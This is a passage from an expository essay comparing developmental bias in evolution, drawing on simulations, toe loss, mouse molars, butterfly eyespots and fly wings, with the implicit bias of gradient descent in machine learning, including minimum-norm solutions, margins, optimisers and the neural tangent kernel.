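When the environment changed every two generations, the population evolved the form that had the most common value of each trait across the three targets. When the environment changed very slowly, development became so specialised for the early targets that it could not adapt its interactions to the later ones. The intermediate rate gave the best memory, but the population did not evolve a network that produced the whole family at any rate.

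### Adapting without foresight

Natural selection favours what is useful now, so it cannot prepare an embryo for an environment that hasn't occurred yet. Watson and colleagues agree that a connection cannot evolve because of a future benefit. In the leg example, the interaction between the hind legs evolved because it was immediately useful in both environments. It would also help in a later environment that favoured long hind legs and short front ones, but only because that environment still required matching hind legs.

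The models also do not use selection between lineages to prepare populations for future environments. Kouvaris and colleagues represented the population by a single average genotype and accepted a mutation only if it raised fitness at that moment. Any later benefit therefore had to come from similarity between the old and new environments.

Uller gives the example of water that tends to be more acidic when it is warmer. If selection favours traits for warm water and traits for acidic water at the same time, the networks that produce them become connected. Later mutations tend to change both sets of traits together, which helps if the water becomes warmer and more acidic than before. But a catastrophe that breaks the usual pattern is hard to adapt to, because development rarely produces combinations very different from those that were useful in the past.

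In the leg example, suppose a new environment favours long left legs and short right ones. About 6 per cent of random embryos would develop this form without interactions, but almost none do with the evolved interactions. The population would therefore adapt more slowly than one that had not evolved them.

Even when the new environment belongs to the same family, selection can fit development too closely to the past. Kouvaris and colleagues changed the environment every 20,000 generations and followed the network for 9 million generations. At first, the network got better at producing both the past targets and the rest of the family. Later, it kept improving on the past targets but got worse on the others. The researchers compare this to a neural network overfitting its training data.

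In the leg example, the population can overfit if it spends three-quarters of its time where four long legs are best. The average interaction between a front leg and a hind leg is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while the interaction within each pair is still 1. Random embryos now develop four long or four short legs more often than a mixture. If later environments favour mixtures as often as four matching legs, the connection between front and hind legs reflects an accident of the population's history.

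The researchers tried three ways of reducing overfitting. Randomly varying the targets delayed it but did not prevent it. Penalizing strong connections kept the network's performance on the whole family near its best, much as stopping training early can prevent a neural network from overfitting. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best, and development produced all eight targets, although selection had favoured only three.

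The leg example illustrates the reason for the difference. A cost that subtracts 0.5 from every connection reduces those within pairs from 1 to 0.5 and the accidental ones from 0.5 to zero. A cost that halves every connection also leaves those within pairs at 0.5, but the accidental ones remain at 0.25. Removing weak connections helps only if they are accidental. If future environments also favour four long legs most of the time, the weak connections between front and hind legs are useful. Both costs are explicit penalties, so their effects are not examples of implicit bias.

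Too high a cost prevented the network from evolving any memory at all. A low cost could also fail to improve generalisation if the population had experienced too few targets. In the 2015 preprint, Kouvaris and colleagues used Hebb's rule to calculate the interactions for every possible set of past targets. With only one or two past targets, the cost had no effect on generalisation. When the past targets made up more than half of the family, a suitable cost always allowed development to produce the remaining targets.

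Finally, to test whether these biases sped up adaptation, the researchers fixed the interactions and let the starting values evolve for up to 2,500 generations towards each target in the family. Networks that had evolved with noise or connection costs adapted faster than the control. But except under the cost that favoured fewer connections, development could not produce one of the targets, so selection on the starting values could not reach it. Past selection had made some forms more common and had also made this one impossible, at least while the interactions stayed fixed.

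### Plasticity and later work

Uller's later work emphasizes plasticity, the ability of organisms with the same genes to develop differently in different environments. For example, a plant may grow taller in the shade. In her book *Developmental Plasticity and Evolution*, the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argued that the mechanisms behind such responses are fundamental causes of adaptation and diversification. In *Twenty years on from Developmental Plasticity and Evolution* (2024), Uller, Milocco and colleagues observe that this once controversial claim now seems widely accepted, but they think biologists still underappreciate development's role in explaining adaptation. Uller and his co-authors made a broader case for development in the book *Evolution Evolving*, also published in 2024.

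Development can also acquire a useful bias through plasticity. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* points out that genetic and environmental changes generally have similar effects on development, so selection for a useful response to the environment can also change how organisms respond to mutations. The paper reports that selection is better at improving the response to the environment than the response to mutations. One likely reason is that every individual in an environment can respond to it, whereas only the carriers of a new mutation show its effect.

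Suppose that cold winters cause an animal to grow thicker fur and store more fat, and selection strengthens this joint response. A later mutation that affects the same part of development may then produce both changes even in a mild winter. This useful pattern of mutations would be a by-product of selection on the response to cold.

*How to fit in* applied the learning analogy to cells that respond to their surroundings. Earlier models had borrowed assumptions from artificial neural networks, such as negative values for gene products, that do not suit real genes. The new model used only concentrations of zero or more. Its cells could still sometimes, though not always, develop a suitable response to conditions that their ancestors had never met, so the result doesn't depend on negative concentrations.

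Other simulations found a smaller benefit. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) found that plastic populations tended to have more genetic variation, and that their traits became more closely correlated when the traits' best values changed together. Yet these populations did not usually respond much faster to selection than populations that had evolved in a constant environment. The genetic correlations also changed rapidly, so they may disappear before they have much effect on long-term evolution.

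### Doubts about how bias evolves

Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, accept that bias can evolve but call natural selection's role "highly controversial". *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* traces the controversy to differences between models. In some, selection on combinations of traits can quickly change how mutations affect those traits, but in others this happens only under fairly restrictive conditions. Selection on the interactions must be strong enough to produce the large biases found in real organisms, and the resulting networks must last long enough to influence repeated adaptations.

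The simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues make both conditions easier to meet. They cycle through the same three targets for millions of generations, which gives selection plenty of time to act on interactions that mutations change only slightly. A natural population may meet a new environment before its network has adapted to the previous ones. However, *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* also notes that bias is, in theory, more likely to evolve when selection acts on many correlated traits.

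A useful bias can arise without past selection. Johnston and colleagues argue that variation is strongly biased towards forms with simple descriptions, such as symmetrical ones. If a simple form happens to be useful, development may produce it often even though selection has never favoured it. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes that bias can also arise when the connections of a network give way slightly under stress. According to the paper, these changes can produce learning and adaptation without natural selection.

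Defenders of the modern synthesis can also object that if past selection produced the bias, selection still directs evolution, only less directly. Svensson and Berger made a similar point about mutation bias. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that development is wholly independent of selection, but Uller and his colleagues don't. A forecast based only on current selection could still be wrong, because two populations with different histories may respond differently to the same environment.

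### What an evolved bias predicts

A fixed limit on development and a bias that past selection has shaped can produce the same pattern of missing forms, but they lead to different predictions when selection changes or when two populations have different histories.

| Situation | Evolved bias | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| selection favours a new combination of traits for many generations | new mutations increasingly produce that combination | the effects of new mutations do not change |
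| related populations have long lived in different environments | their mutations produce different variants, which match their past environments | their mutations have the same limits |
| a new environment recombines the demands of earlier ones | useful variants are more common than in a population without that history | past environments make no difference |

To test the first prediction, biologists would have to examine new mutations before selection removes any, because existing variation also reflects selection. They would also have to wait many generations, because a bias that hasn't changed after only a few may be evolving slowly.

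The third prediction requires an independent way of deciding whether a new environment resembles earlier ones. Otherwise, a biologist could explain any result by deciding afterwards whether the environments were similar. Cases where the prediction is that past selection will hinder adaptation are useful for testing it. For example, a population whose environments have always favoured equal left and right legs should adapt more slowly to an environment that favours unequal legs than a population without that history, even if selection is equally strong in both.

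## What experiments and comparisons of species show

A biologist cannot test for developmental bias just by measuring the animals in a wild population, because selection has already removed some of the variants that development produced. Suppose 100 young include 25 each with long thick, long thin, short thick and short thin limbs. If 20 of the long thin ones and 20 of the short thick ones die early, 50 of the 60 survivors have either long thick or short thin limbs. Limb length and thickness are now correlated, even though development had no bias.

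Selection can also hide a bias. Cai and colleagues describe a study of the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata* in which the effects of new mutations were more restricted than the variation already in the population. Measuring only the existing variation would have made the bias look weaker than it was.

A test therefore has to measure variability, meaning what development tends to produce, rather than the variation left after selection. Biologists can disturb embryos directly, or let mutations accumulate in laboratory lines protected from selection. They can also compare the left and right sides of the same animal. Rohner and Berger explain that both sides have the same genes and surroundings, so random differences between them come from small accidents during development.

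Mutation experiments usually sample few mutations, and some DNA changes are more frequent than others for reasons unrelated to development. Measuring left-right differences avoids the second problem, but offspring don't inherit these differences, so a biologist must check separately that mutations affect the same traits. Breeding experiments address a slightly different question, whether selection can move a population in a chosen direction using the variation it has.

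### Lost toes and the sizes of teeth

Frogs and salamanders have both lost toes many times during their evolution. In the interview by Arthur and Falkenberg, Arthur explains that frog lineages tend to lose the same toes as each other, as do lineages of newts and salamanders, but the two groups lose different toes. Frogs usually lose the innermost toe first, and salamanders the outermost.

In the 1980s, Alberch and Emily Gale tested whether development could explain this difference. They treated the growing limbs of frogs and salamanders with colchicine, a drug that stops cells dividing, leaving fewer cells to form toes. Each group most readily lost the toes that its lineages had tended to lose in evolution. In Arthur's view, this definitely shows that the mechanics of development are involved in the evolutionary trends.

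The experiment is good evidence that development influences the direction of evolution. Selection may well explain why a lineage lost toes, but it can't directly explain which toe disappears from a drug-treated limb, although it may have shaped how the toes develop. The experiment is weaker evidence that development limits what can evolve, because a toe that rarely disappears might still be lost under strong selection.

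In 2007, Kathryn Kavanagh, Alistair Evans and Jukka Jernvall used experiments on mouse embryos to predict the teeth of other species. The three molars on each side of a mouse's jaw form one after another, from front to back. The researchers found that the first molar inhibits the growth of those behind it, while surrounding tissue promotes it. When they separated the later molars from the first in a dish, they developed sooner and grew larger.

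They summarised the balance between the two influences in a simple rule. If a is the strength of activation, i is the strength of inhibition and the first molar has a size of 1, the size of molar number n is

1 + (a/i − 1)(n − 1)

The table applies the rule to three values of a/i.

| a/i | First molar | Second molar | Third molar | Second molar's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | one third |
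| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | one third |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | one third |

The second molar always makes up a third of the total, because its size is halfway between those of its neighbours. If a/i falls to 0.5, the third molar disappears. When tested on other species of mice and rats with various diets, the rule predicted their molar proportions well.

This result is evidence that development both limits and directs evolution. The rule excludes a jaw whose second molar is the largest, for instance, but it also makes coordinated changes easy. A change in a/i alters the second and third molars together, so a species can evolve new proportions without a separate mutation for each tooth. Falkenberg suggested to Arthur that development here makes some evolutionary changes possible as well as ruling others out. Selection, for example through diet, still determines the direction in which a species' proportions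 change.

Selection may also help keep species on the path. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes two later studies that used the rule to define which sets of molars are possible. One concluded that the observed variation results from stabilising selection, which acts against forms far from the optimum, and that development "enforces" this selection.

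### Butterfly eyespots

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has two main eyespots on each forewing, one towards the front and one towards the back. Each has a white centre, a black disc and a golden outer ring. Patrícia Beldade and colleagues (2002) changed the sizes of the two eyespots relative to each other through artificial selection. Cerisse Allen and colleagues (2008) tried to do the same with colour. They could make both eyespots blacker or both more golden, but not one blacker and the other more golden.

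The way eyespots develop may explain the difference. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal that weakens with distance. Surrounding cells turn white, black or yellow depending on how much signal they receive, and those that receive too little keep the wing's brown background colour. Each centre can release a different amount of signal, so the eyespots can differ in size. But the signal levels at which cells switch from one colour to the next seem to be the same across the wing surface, so a change in these levels affects both eyespots.

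Arthur describes the size experiment as selection overcoming bias. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, interpret it as showing little or no bias in size. Either way, any bias in relative size was too weak to stop the breeders. The colour experiment is evidence of a limit, but only for the variation in one laboratory population over the generations the researchers bred. That population may have lacked a rare mutation that separated the colours of the two eyespots.

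Brattström and colleagues examined whether the same difference between size and colour appears across species. They photographed 1,249 male butterflies from 288 species and subspecies in the group that includes *Bicyclus*, and measured how much of each eyespot was yellow. The sizes of the two eyespots did not tend strongly to change together, but in most of the butterflies their yellow shares were closely correlated, as the breeding experiments would suggest.

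The exception was *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar. Most of its species have a much broader yellow ring on the rear eyespot than on the front one. The difference in colour between the eyespots also evolved faster in *Heteropsis* than in most other groups, and it kept changing along many branches of the family tree. A switch from one fixed ratio to another would have produced a single burst of change followed by a slow period.

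To find out what had changed in development, the researchers operated on 473 pupae of *Heteropsis iboina*. They cut out the signalling centre of the rear eyespot and moved it to one of five places further forward on the wing. There it produced an eyespot with a yellow ring that was narrow except where the signal had crossed a particular vein into the rear part of the wing, where it was broad. The signal came from the same cells, so the difference had to be in how the surrounding tissue responded. In *Heteropsis*, the signal level at which yellow gives way to brown is no longer the same across the wing.

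The older term "constraint" fits this case well. The shared response kept the two eyespots similar, and their colours diversified once that response was lost. There is little sign that it had pushed other species towards any particular colour. But one lineage escaped it, so Brattström and colleagues call it a bias rather than a strict constraint.

It is less certain that the release alone caused the faster evolution. *Heteropsis* butterflies open and close their wings quickly when they land, which exposes the eyespots and may startle predators. In other genera, eyespots mainly draw attacks away from the body. Selection on the eyespots may therefore have changed as well, and because the release happened only once, the two causes are hard to tell apart. The researchers recommend further breeding experiments on a few *Heteropsis* species whose eyespots still match. If selection could not separate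 the colours in these species but could in their relatives, it would be much clearer that development made the difference.

### Two circuits that make the same stripe

Researchers can trace a bias to its cause more easily in a system they have built themselves. The artificial gene circuits in *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* each contain three genes, including one that responds to the sugar arabinose and one that makes a green fluorescent protein. When bacteria with these circuits grow on a surface where the amount of arabinose changes gradually, they glow only where the amount is medium, which produces a stripe.

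Both circuits turn on the green gene only at medium sugar levels, but they do so differently. In the "opposing gradients" circuit, the green gene is on unless another gene represses it. One gene represses it where there is little sugar, and another where there is a lot. In the "concurring gradients" circuit, the green gene needs an activator to turn on. Both the activator and a repressor increase with the amount of sugar, but at medium levels there is enough activator to turn the gene on and not yet enough repressor to turn it off.

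The researchers mutated the DNA that controls each gene, then classified the patterns of 234 mutants of the first circuit and 215 of the second. The table gives the percentage of mutants with each pattern, averaged over the three genes.

| Pattern as sugar increases | Opposing gradients | Concurring gradients |
|---|---|---|
| stripe, as before | 33 | 46 |
| activity falls | 30 | 18 |
| activity rises | 15 | 23 |
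| activity stays the same | 8 | 0 |
| almost no activity | 13 | 13 |
| other | under 1 | under 1 |

Selection did not cause these differences, because the researchers picked the mutants at random. The circuits differ in flat patterns because the same damage can affect them differently. Both contain the same stretch of DNA where the repressor of the green gene binds. If a mutation destroys this site in the opposing circuit, the green gene stays on regardless of the sugar level, and the pattern is flat. In the concurring circuit, the green gene still depends on an activator that increases with the sugar level, so the same damage produces a rising pattern.

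The zero in the table may reflect a low probability rather than a limit. The researchers' mathematical model of the circuits predicted flat patterns in 1.7 per cent of concurring circuits with mutations in the gene that responds to sugar. At that rate, a sample of about 80 such mutants would contain no flat pattern about a quarter of the time.

In the original concurring circuit, mutations in the green gene's control region never produced a falling pattern. The researchers repeated the test with two versions of the circuit that carried further mutations but still made a stripe, and 3 per cent and 1.3 per cent of the mutants had falling patterns. Flat patterns still did not appear. The way a circuit works therefore affected which patterns could appear more than the exact strengths of its connections did. The experiment doesn't show how much such biases matter over long periods of evolution.

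### Fly wings over 185 million years

Fly wings are useful for studying evolution over long periods because biologists can compare the same points, such as where veins meet, on the wings of very different species. The positions of these points, corrected for wing size, describe the wing's shape.

*Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (Houle, Bolstad and colleagues, 2017) compared the effects of new mutations on wing shape in *Drosophila melanogaster* with the differences that had evolved among species over 40 million years. It used measurements of more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and related species. The more mutations altered an aspect of wing shape, the more species differed in it, in almost exact proportion.

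To exclude the effect of uneven mutation rates, Rohner and Berger used left-right differences instead. They measured both wings of 87 males of *Sepsis punctum*, a small black fly that last shared an ancestor with fruit flies about 64 million years ago. They tested how well the amount of left-right difference in each direction of shape change predicted other kinds of variation. In the table, r² ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

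| What the left-right differences predicted | r² |
|---|---|
| genetic variation within *Sepsis punctum* | 0.83 |
| divergence among 36 species and subspecies of its family | 0.77 |
| effects of new mutations in *Drosophila melanogaster* | 0.76 |
| divergence among fruit flies and their relatives | 0.38 |

The agreement with mutations means that accidents of development and genetic changes affect wing shape in similar ways. The last value is much lower, but random differences between an individual's two wings in one species still predict something about the evolution of another family.

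Adaptation over shorter periods matched developmental variation less closely. Populations of *Sepsis punctum* from different latitudes differ mainly in how wide their wings are for their length, which probably reflects adaptation to climate. This direction of shape change accounted for 14 per cent of the developmental variation, compared with about 5 per cent for a random direction and 24 per cent for the direction in which shape changes with body size. Rohner and Berger conclude that at least some useful aspects of wing shape can evolve fairly freely.

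*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* extended the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years, using drawings and photographs from the scientific literature. Divergence had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects of mutations and 0.87 with left-right differences. However, the relation was less than proportional. A direction of shape with ten times as much mutational variance as another had only about 4.6 times as much variance among species.

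These results are much stronger evidence that developmental bias directs evolution than that it limits what can evolve. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, point out that fruit flies have substantial genetic variation in every measured dimension of wing shape. Every dimension could therefore evolve, but species still diverged most where development produced the most variation.

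The pattern may not be limited to wings. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* mentions a similar match between the effects of mutations and the evolution of embryo size in nematode worms over 100 million years. It calls such results remarkable because some of the studies effectively measured mutations in only one genetic background. The effects of mutations could have changed many times since the species separated.

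### Why did wing shape evolve so slowly?

Wing shape has evolved far too slowly to support the simplest explanation for the match, which is that a shortage of suitable mutations limited evolution, so wings changed most where mutations were most plentiful. Under random drift alone, the variance among species should grow each generation by twice the new mutational variance. Even at one generation a year, the expected divergence would be about 10,000 times what *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* reports. Most of these species have more than one generation a year, so the real gap is larger.

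Even the directions where mutations had the smallest effects should therefore have had enough variation. Rohner and Berger also found that wings had not evolved faster along branches of the family tree where the change followed the most variable directions. The correlations were slightly negative, at −0.23 for left-right differences and −0.15 for mutations. If a shortage of variation had been slowing wing evolution, the correlations should have been clearly positive.

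Rohner and Berger consider it more plausible that long-lasting selection shaped both development and the differences among species. If a larger wing works best with a slightly different shape, selection would keep the wings of different species close to this relation between size and shape. It might also gradually change development so that mutations altered size and shape in the same combination. Development would then predict evolution because selection had shaped both.

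Selection on how wing shape changes with size may explain part of the match between developmental variation and divergence among species, but not all of it. Across 127 species, wing shape changed with size along a direction in which both developmental variation and divergence were unusually large. With the effect of size removed, divergence still correlated with the effects of mutations at 0.82 and with left-right differences at 0.79.

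Another possibility, which Houle and his colleagues had raised, is that most mutations affecting wings also damage other parts of the fly, making the variation mostly useless. Rohner and Berger looked for such damage in 71 laboratory lines of *Sepsis punctum*. They found no relationship between wing shape and survival, lifespan, body size, speed of development or early reproduction, although they admit the experiment could have missed small effects.

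A larger experiment did find selection against unusual wings. Brändén and De Lisle placed each *Drosophila melanogaster* fly they tested in a vial with a competitor and a mate, and counted how many of the offspring were its own. Among 1,806 flies with complete measurements, those whose wings were further from the average shape had fewer offspring, mainly among males. Brändén and De Lisle suggest that the earlier study missed this selection because it focused on female fitness.

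Wing shape itself probably had little effect on the flies' fitness. The flies lived in small vials, where flying well is of little use, and 29 flies that lacked certain wing veins had no detectable disadvantage. Brändén and De Lisle therefore think that mutations affecting wing shape also harmed other traits. Selection against these side effects would hold back the evolution of the wing even if its exact shape were unimportant.

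They then calculated how much species would diverge if this selection opposed random drift around a single best shape. The result matched the real species if the effective population size was about 140. Drift is weaker in larger populations, and some estimates for *Drosophila melanogaster* exceed a million. At that size, species would diverge less than they actually have, so the best shape must have differed among species or changed over time, which the simple model leaves out. Selection of this kind can make evolution slow enough, but the model can't explain why some aspects of shape vary more than others. Brändén and De Lisle consider development a more likely cause of those differences.

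Selection on a single trait might have a similar effect. In *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, Cai (2026) simulated 20 populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations. Mutations affected wing size and 24 measures of shape together, as they do in real flies, but selection acted only on size. Shape still diverged most where mutations had the largest effects, but about 100 times more slowly than without selection. This slowdown is well short of 10,000-fold, though Cai notes that divergence would be even slower if selection were stronger or the best size changed more slowly.

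As this model predicts, wing size in real flies has less genetic variation than any of the shape measures, relative to how much new mutations affect each trait. This suggests that selection has removed more of the variation in size. However, the model assumes that the effects of mutations stay roughly the same for millions of years. It doesn't explain where the pattern of these effects came from, so it leaves open whether earlier selection shaped development.

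In both models, selection kept wing evolution slow, and the uneven effects of mutations made some aspects of shape diverge more than others. If this is right, development influenced the direction of wing evolution but was not the main limit on its speed. The match between development and divergence is strong enough to support predictions, but it isn't enough by itself to establish whether development caused the divergence or selection caused both.

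### Adaptive radiations

In an adaptive radiation, one lineage splits rapidly into many species with different ways of life, often after reaching a new environment. Lake Victoria, for instance, has more than 500 species of cichlid fish that evolved within about 10,000 years. Similar-looking cichlids have also evolved independently in other African lakes. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* argues that this repetition requires similar developmental biases as well as similar selection, because related species inherit much the same way of developing.

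Experiments on sticklebacks provide some support for the idea that developmental bias directs evolution. Marine sticklebacks, which resemble the ancestors of the slender and deep-bodied lake forms, can develop feeding structures like those of either form depending on their environment, without any genetic change. The developmental system could therefore produce this variation before the lake forms evolved, although earlier selection may have favoured the ability to respond to different conditions.

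Recent comparisons have found similar patterns in other animals. The skulls of ruminants, such as cattle and deer, differ mostly along a single direction, in which face length changes with skull size. Cai mentions comparable results for the hind limbs of frogs and the bodies of *Pristurus* geckos. These patterns show that species often diverge along a few directions, but they are weaker evidence of developmental bias than experiments on embryos, because selection could favour the same relation between size and shape in every species.

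Much of the other evidence from radiations relies on the G matrix, so G's stability matters. According to the same review of adaptive radiations, 74 per cent of the studies in one survey found broadly similar G matrices across populations, species, sexes or experimental treatments. G diverged in species under different selection, and it also differed between forms of a wildflower adapted to different habitats. A lineage may therefore follow its line of least resistance at first and later evolve a different one.

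Lineages follow their original line for different lengths of time. Sticklebacks have followed theirs for at least 4 million years, as far back as the data go. Rodents followed theirs for about 6.5 million years and then departed from it, so the line was not an absolute limit.

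## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit equally well

Evolutionary biologists have to infer developmental bias from experiments and comparisons of species, but mathematicians can derive the corresponding bias exactly for simple models trained by gradient descent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which interpolating solution (one that fits the training data exactly) a model reaches depends on the training algorithm, the parameters' starting values, how the parameters enter the model and the path that training takes.

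### The nearest solution

Suppose in the fruit model, two apples and one pear together cost 5 euros. If an apple costs a and a pear costs b, every pair of prices with 2a + b = 5 fits. The loss is (2a + b − 5)², so its slope is 4(2a + b − 5) with respect to a and 2(2a + b − 5) with respect to b. The first slope is always twice the second, so each step changes the apple's price twice as much as the pear's. Training can therefore move the prices only along a line in the direction (2, 1).

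From (0, 0), this line meets the solutions at (2, 1). With a step size of 0.05, the first three steps reach (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875), and each step halves the remaining distance. A step size of 0.1 would reach (2, 1) in a single step. From (3, 4), where both prices are too high, the same rule reaches (1, 3).

Each end point is the solution nearest to where that run started. The direction (2, 1) is at right angles to the line of solutions, as is the shortest path from any point to that line. From (0, 0), the distance to (2, 1) is about 2.24, while the distance to (1, 3) is about 3.16.

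*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why this holds for any linear model trained to zero loss with squared error or a similar loss. Each training example can push the parameters only in the direction of its own inputs. A thousand examples can therefore move a model with a million parameters in at most 1,000 directions, and the model stays where it started in the rest. The end point doesn't depend on the step size, or on whether each step uses all the examples or a random few. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, doesn't change it either if the parameters start at zero.

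Which solution is nearest depends on the units, however, just as the shape of the cloud of limbs did. If the model stored the pear's price in tens of euros, training from zero would end with apples at about 0.10 euros and pears at about 4.81 euros.

### A restricted path and a preferred end point

Because a changes by 2 whenever b changes by 1, a − 2b stays constant during training. It is 0 if training starts at (0, 0) and −5 if it starts at (3, 4). From any given starting point, training can therefore reach only one of the infinitely many solutions, however long it runs.

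Gradient descent can still reach every solution from some starting point. Training ends with free apples and pears at 5 euros if it starts at (2, 6), or at any other point where a − 2b is −10. If the starting prices come from a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 68 per cent of runs end within 1 unit of (2, 1) and about 95 per cent within 2 units. Across many runs, the same theorem therefore implies only a tendency to end near (2, 1).

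Both readings are correct, and they differ only in whether the starting point is fixed. A solution is "impossible" only under some condition, as was true of forms that a single mutation cannot produce.

The population with a covariance of 1 between limb length and width could also move along only one line, and it stopped short of the fitness peak. But the fruit model reaches zero loss, because the one direction open to it is the one that reduces the loss fastest. The restriction affects only which of the equally good solutions it reaches.

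### The widest margin

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied linear models that sort examples into two classes. If the examples are points on a graph and a straight line can separate the two classes, usually many lines can. A line's margin is its distance from the closest example, so the line with the widest margin is as far as possible from both classes.

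The usual classification losses never quite reach zero. Once every example is on the correct side of the line, scaling up all the parameters together always lowers the loss further, because it makes the model more confident without moving the line. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction determines where the line is. Soudry and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, the parameters converge from any starting point to the direction that gives the widest-margin line.

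This happens because the examples closest to the line come to dominate the gradient. Suppose one example is 1 unit from the line and another is 2 units away, and each contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−dL), where d is its distance from the line and L is the length of the parameter vector. When L is 1, the closer example counts about 2.7 times as much as the other. When L is 10, it counts about 22,000 times as much. Later steps therefore depend almost entirely on the closest examples and turn the line away from them until no further turn would widen the margin.

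In the fruit model the starting point always affects the result. Here its influence fades as the parameters grow and the starting values become negligible by comparison, but this takes a very long time. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, while the gap between the current direction and the widest-margin direction is roughly proportional to 1/log t. Going from 1,000 steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap, and halving it again would take a trillion steps.

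The limit therefore strictly restricts the solution, but no real training run reaches it. After any finite number of steps, the line may still depend on where training started. Vardi describes networks in which the size of the starting values largely determines the solution if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁰. He also cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that a linear model can predict well long before it approaches the widest margin, because most examples already have a large enough margin.

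Soudry and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why a classifier can keep improving on new data long after it has classified every training example correctly, since the margin can still be growing.

### How the optimiser changes the solution

An optimiser is the rule that determines each step from the slopes. Gradient descent is one such rule, and others lead to different solutions in the fruit model. The table assumes small steps. The last method in the table multiplies prices instead of adding to them, so it cannot start with prices of zero.

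| Optimiser | How it changes the prices | Start | End | Predicted price of one apple and three pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | in proportion to their slopes | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5.0 |
| coordinate descent | only the price with the steepest slope | (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| sign descent | both by the same amount | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 6.7 |
| multiplicative updates | by factors that depend on their slopes | (0.01, 0.01) | (2.42, 0.16) | 2.9 |

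All four solutions fit the training example perfectly. In this case, each of the first three optimisers reaches the solution that is smallest by its own measure. Gradient descent minimises the sum of the squared prices, coordinate descent minimises the sum of the prices, and sign descent minimises the higher price.

For squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that every optimiser in the mirror descent family, which includes gradient descent and multiplicative updates, ends at the solution closest to its starting point by its own measure of distance. This does not hold for all optimisers. They also give an example with three parameters and two training examples in which an optimiser outside the family does not reach the solution closest by its own measure, even with infinitely small steps.

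The pattern is more reliable for separable classification. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that every steepest descent method, including coordinate descent and sign descent, reaches the widest margin under its own measure of distance if the steps are small enough. AdaGrad, which takes smaller steps for parameters whose slopes have been large in the past, is an exception. Its early steps have a lasting effect on the size of later ones, so its solution depends on the starting point and the chosen step size.

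The implicit bias of training depends on the optimiser as well as the data, so an engineer who switches optimisers may get a different solution without changing the loss.

### Margins in deep networks

Most of these theorems concern linear models. By 2020 researchers had extended the margin result to homogeneous networks, in which doubling all the parameters multiplies every output by the same factor. A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn is homogeneous, because doubling both weights quadruples the output. But many practical networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the bias of such networks was poorly understood when Vardi wrote his survey in 2022.

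*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to many networks with residual connections. This is possible because these networks become nearly homogeneous as their parameters grow, and in classification the parameters keep growing. Suppose a network's output is (1 + w₁) × w₂ times its input, where the 1 comes from a residual connection. If both weights are 1, doubling them triples the output. If both are 100, doubling them multiplies the output by 3.98, close to the factor of 4 it would be without the residual connection.

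Cai, Zhou and colleagues proved that the margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, then increases almost steadily and that the direction of the parameters converges. The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the widest margin. Every widest-margin solution of these networks meets these conditions, but other solutions may too, just as ground is level both at the top of a hill and at the bottom of a valley. Training therefore tends towards wide margins but may not reach the widest one.

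The proof also assumes that the loss is already very small and that each step uses all the training data. It covers the architecture of practical networks better than their training, which usually uses random batches and other optimisers. One such optimiser, Muon, rescales each layer's step so that it is equally strong in every direction in which it acts. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to Muon and related methods, each with its own measure of size. For linear classifiers, *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof that Muon maximises a margin based on how far a layer can stretch its input. This proof requires Muon to rescale steps exactly, and the paper's subtitle, *When Muon Loses Its Spectral Implicit Bias*, indicates that the bias is not guaranteed.

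Much less is known about networks that predict quantities with squared loss. Vardi reports that even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, no meaningful measure of size is always smallest at the solution gradient descent reaches. But gradient descent is still biased toward small solutions, because when it starts from zero, the parameter vector it reaches is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits.

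### How predictions change during training

The theorems so far mostly concern where training ends. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described how a network's predictions change on the way there:

df/dt = −K∇L

Here f lists the network's outputs on the training examples, and ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each output. K, the neural tangent kernel, is a table whose entry for two examples measures how strongly a training step that raises the output on one also raises the output on the other.

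With infinitely small steps, the equation holds for any smooth network, but K depends on the current parameters and so usually changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. It is also constant in a linear model of any size, where each entry of K is the dot product of two examples' inputs.

Suppose one basket contains 1 kilogram of apples, and another contains 0.8 kilograms of apples and 0.6 kilograms of pears. The entry for the two baskets is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the entry for each basket with itself is 1. These entries form the same table as the G matrix for limbs with a covariance of 0.8.

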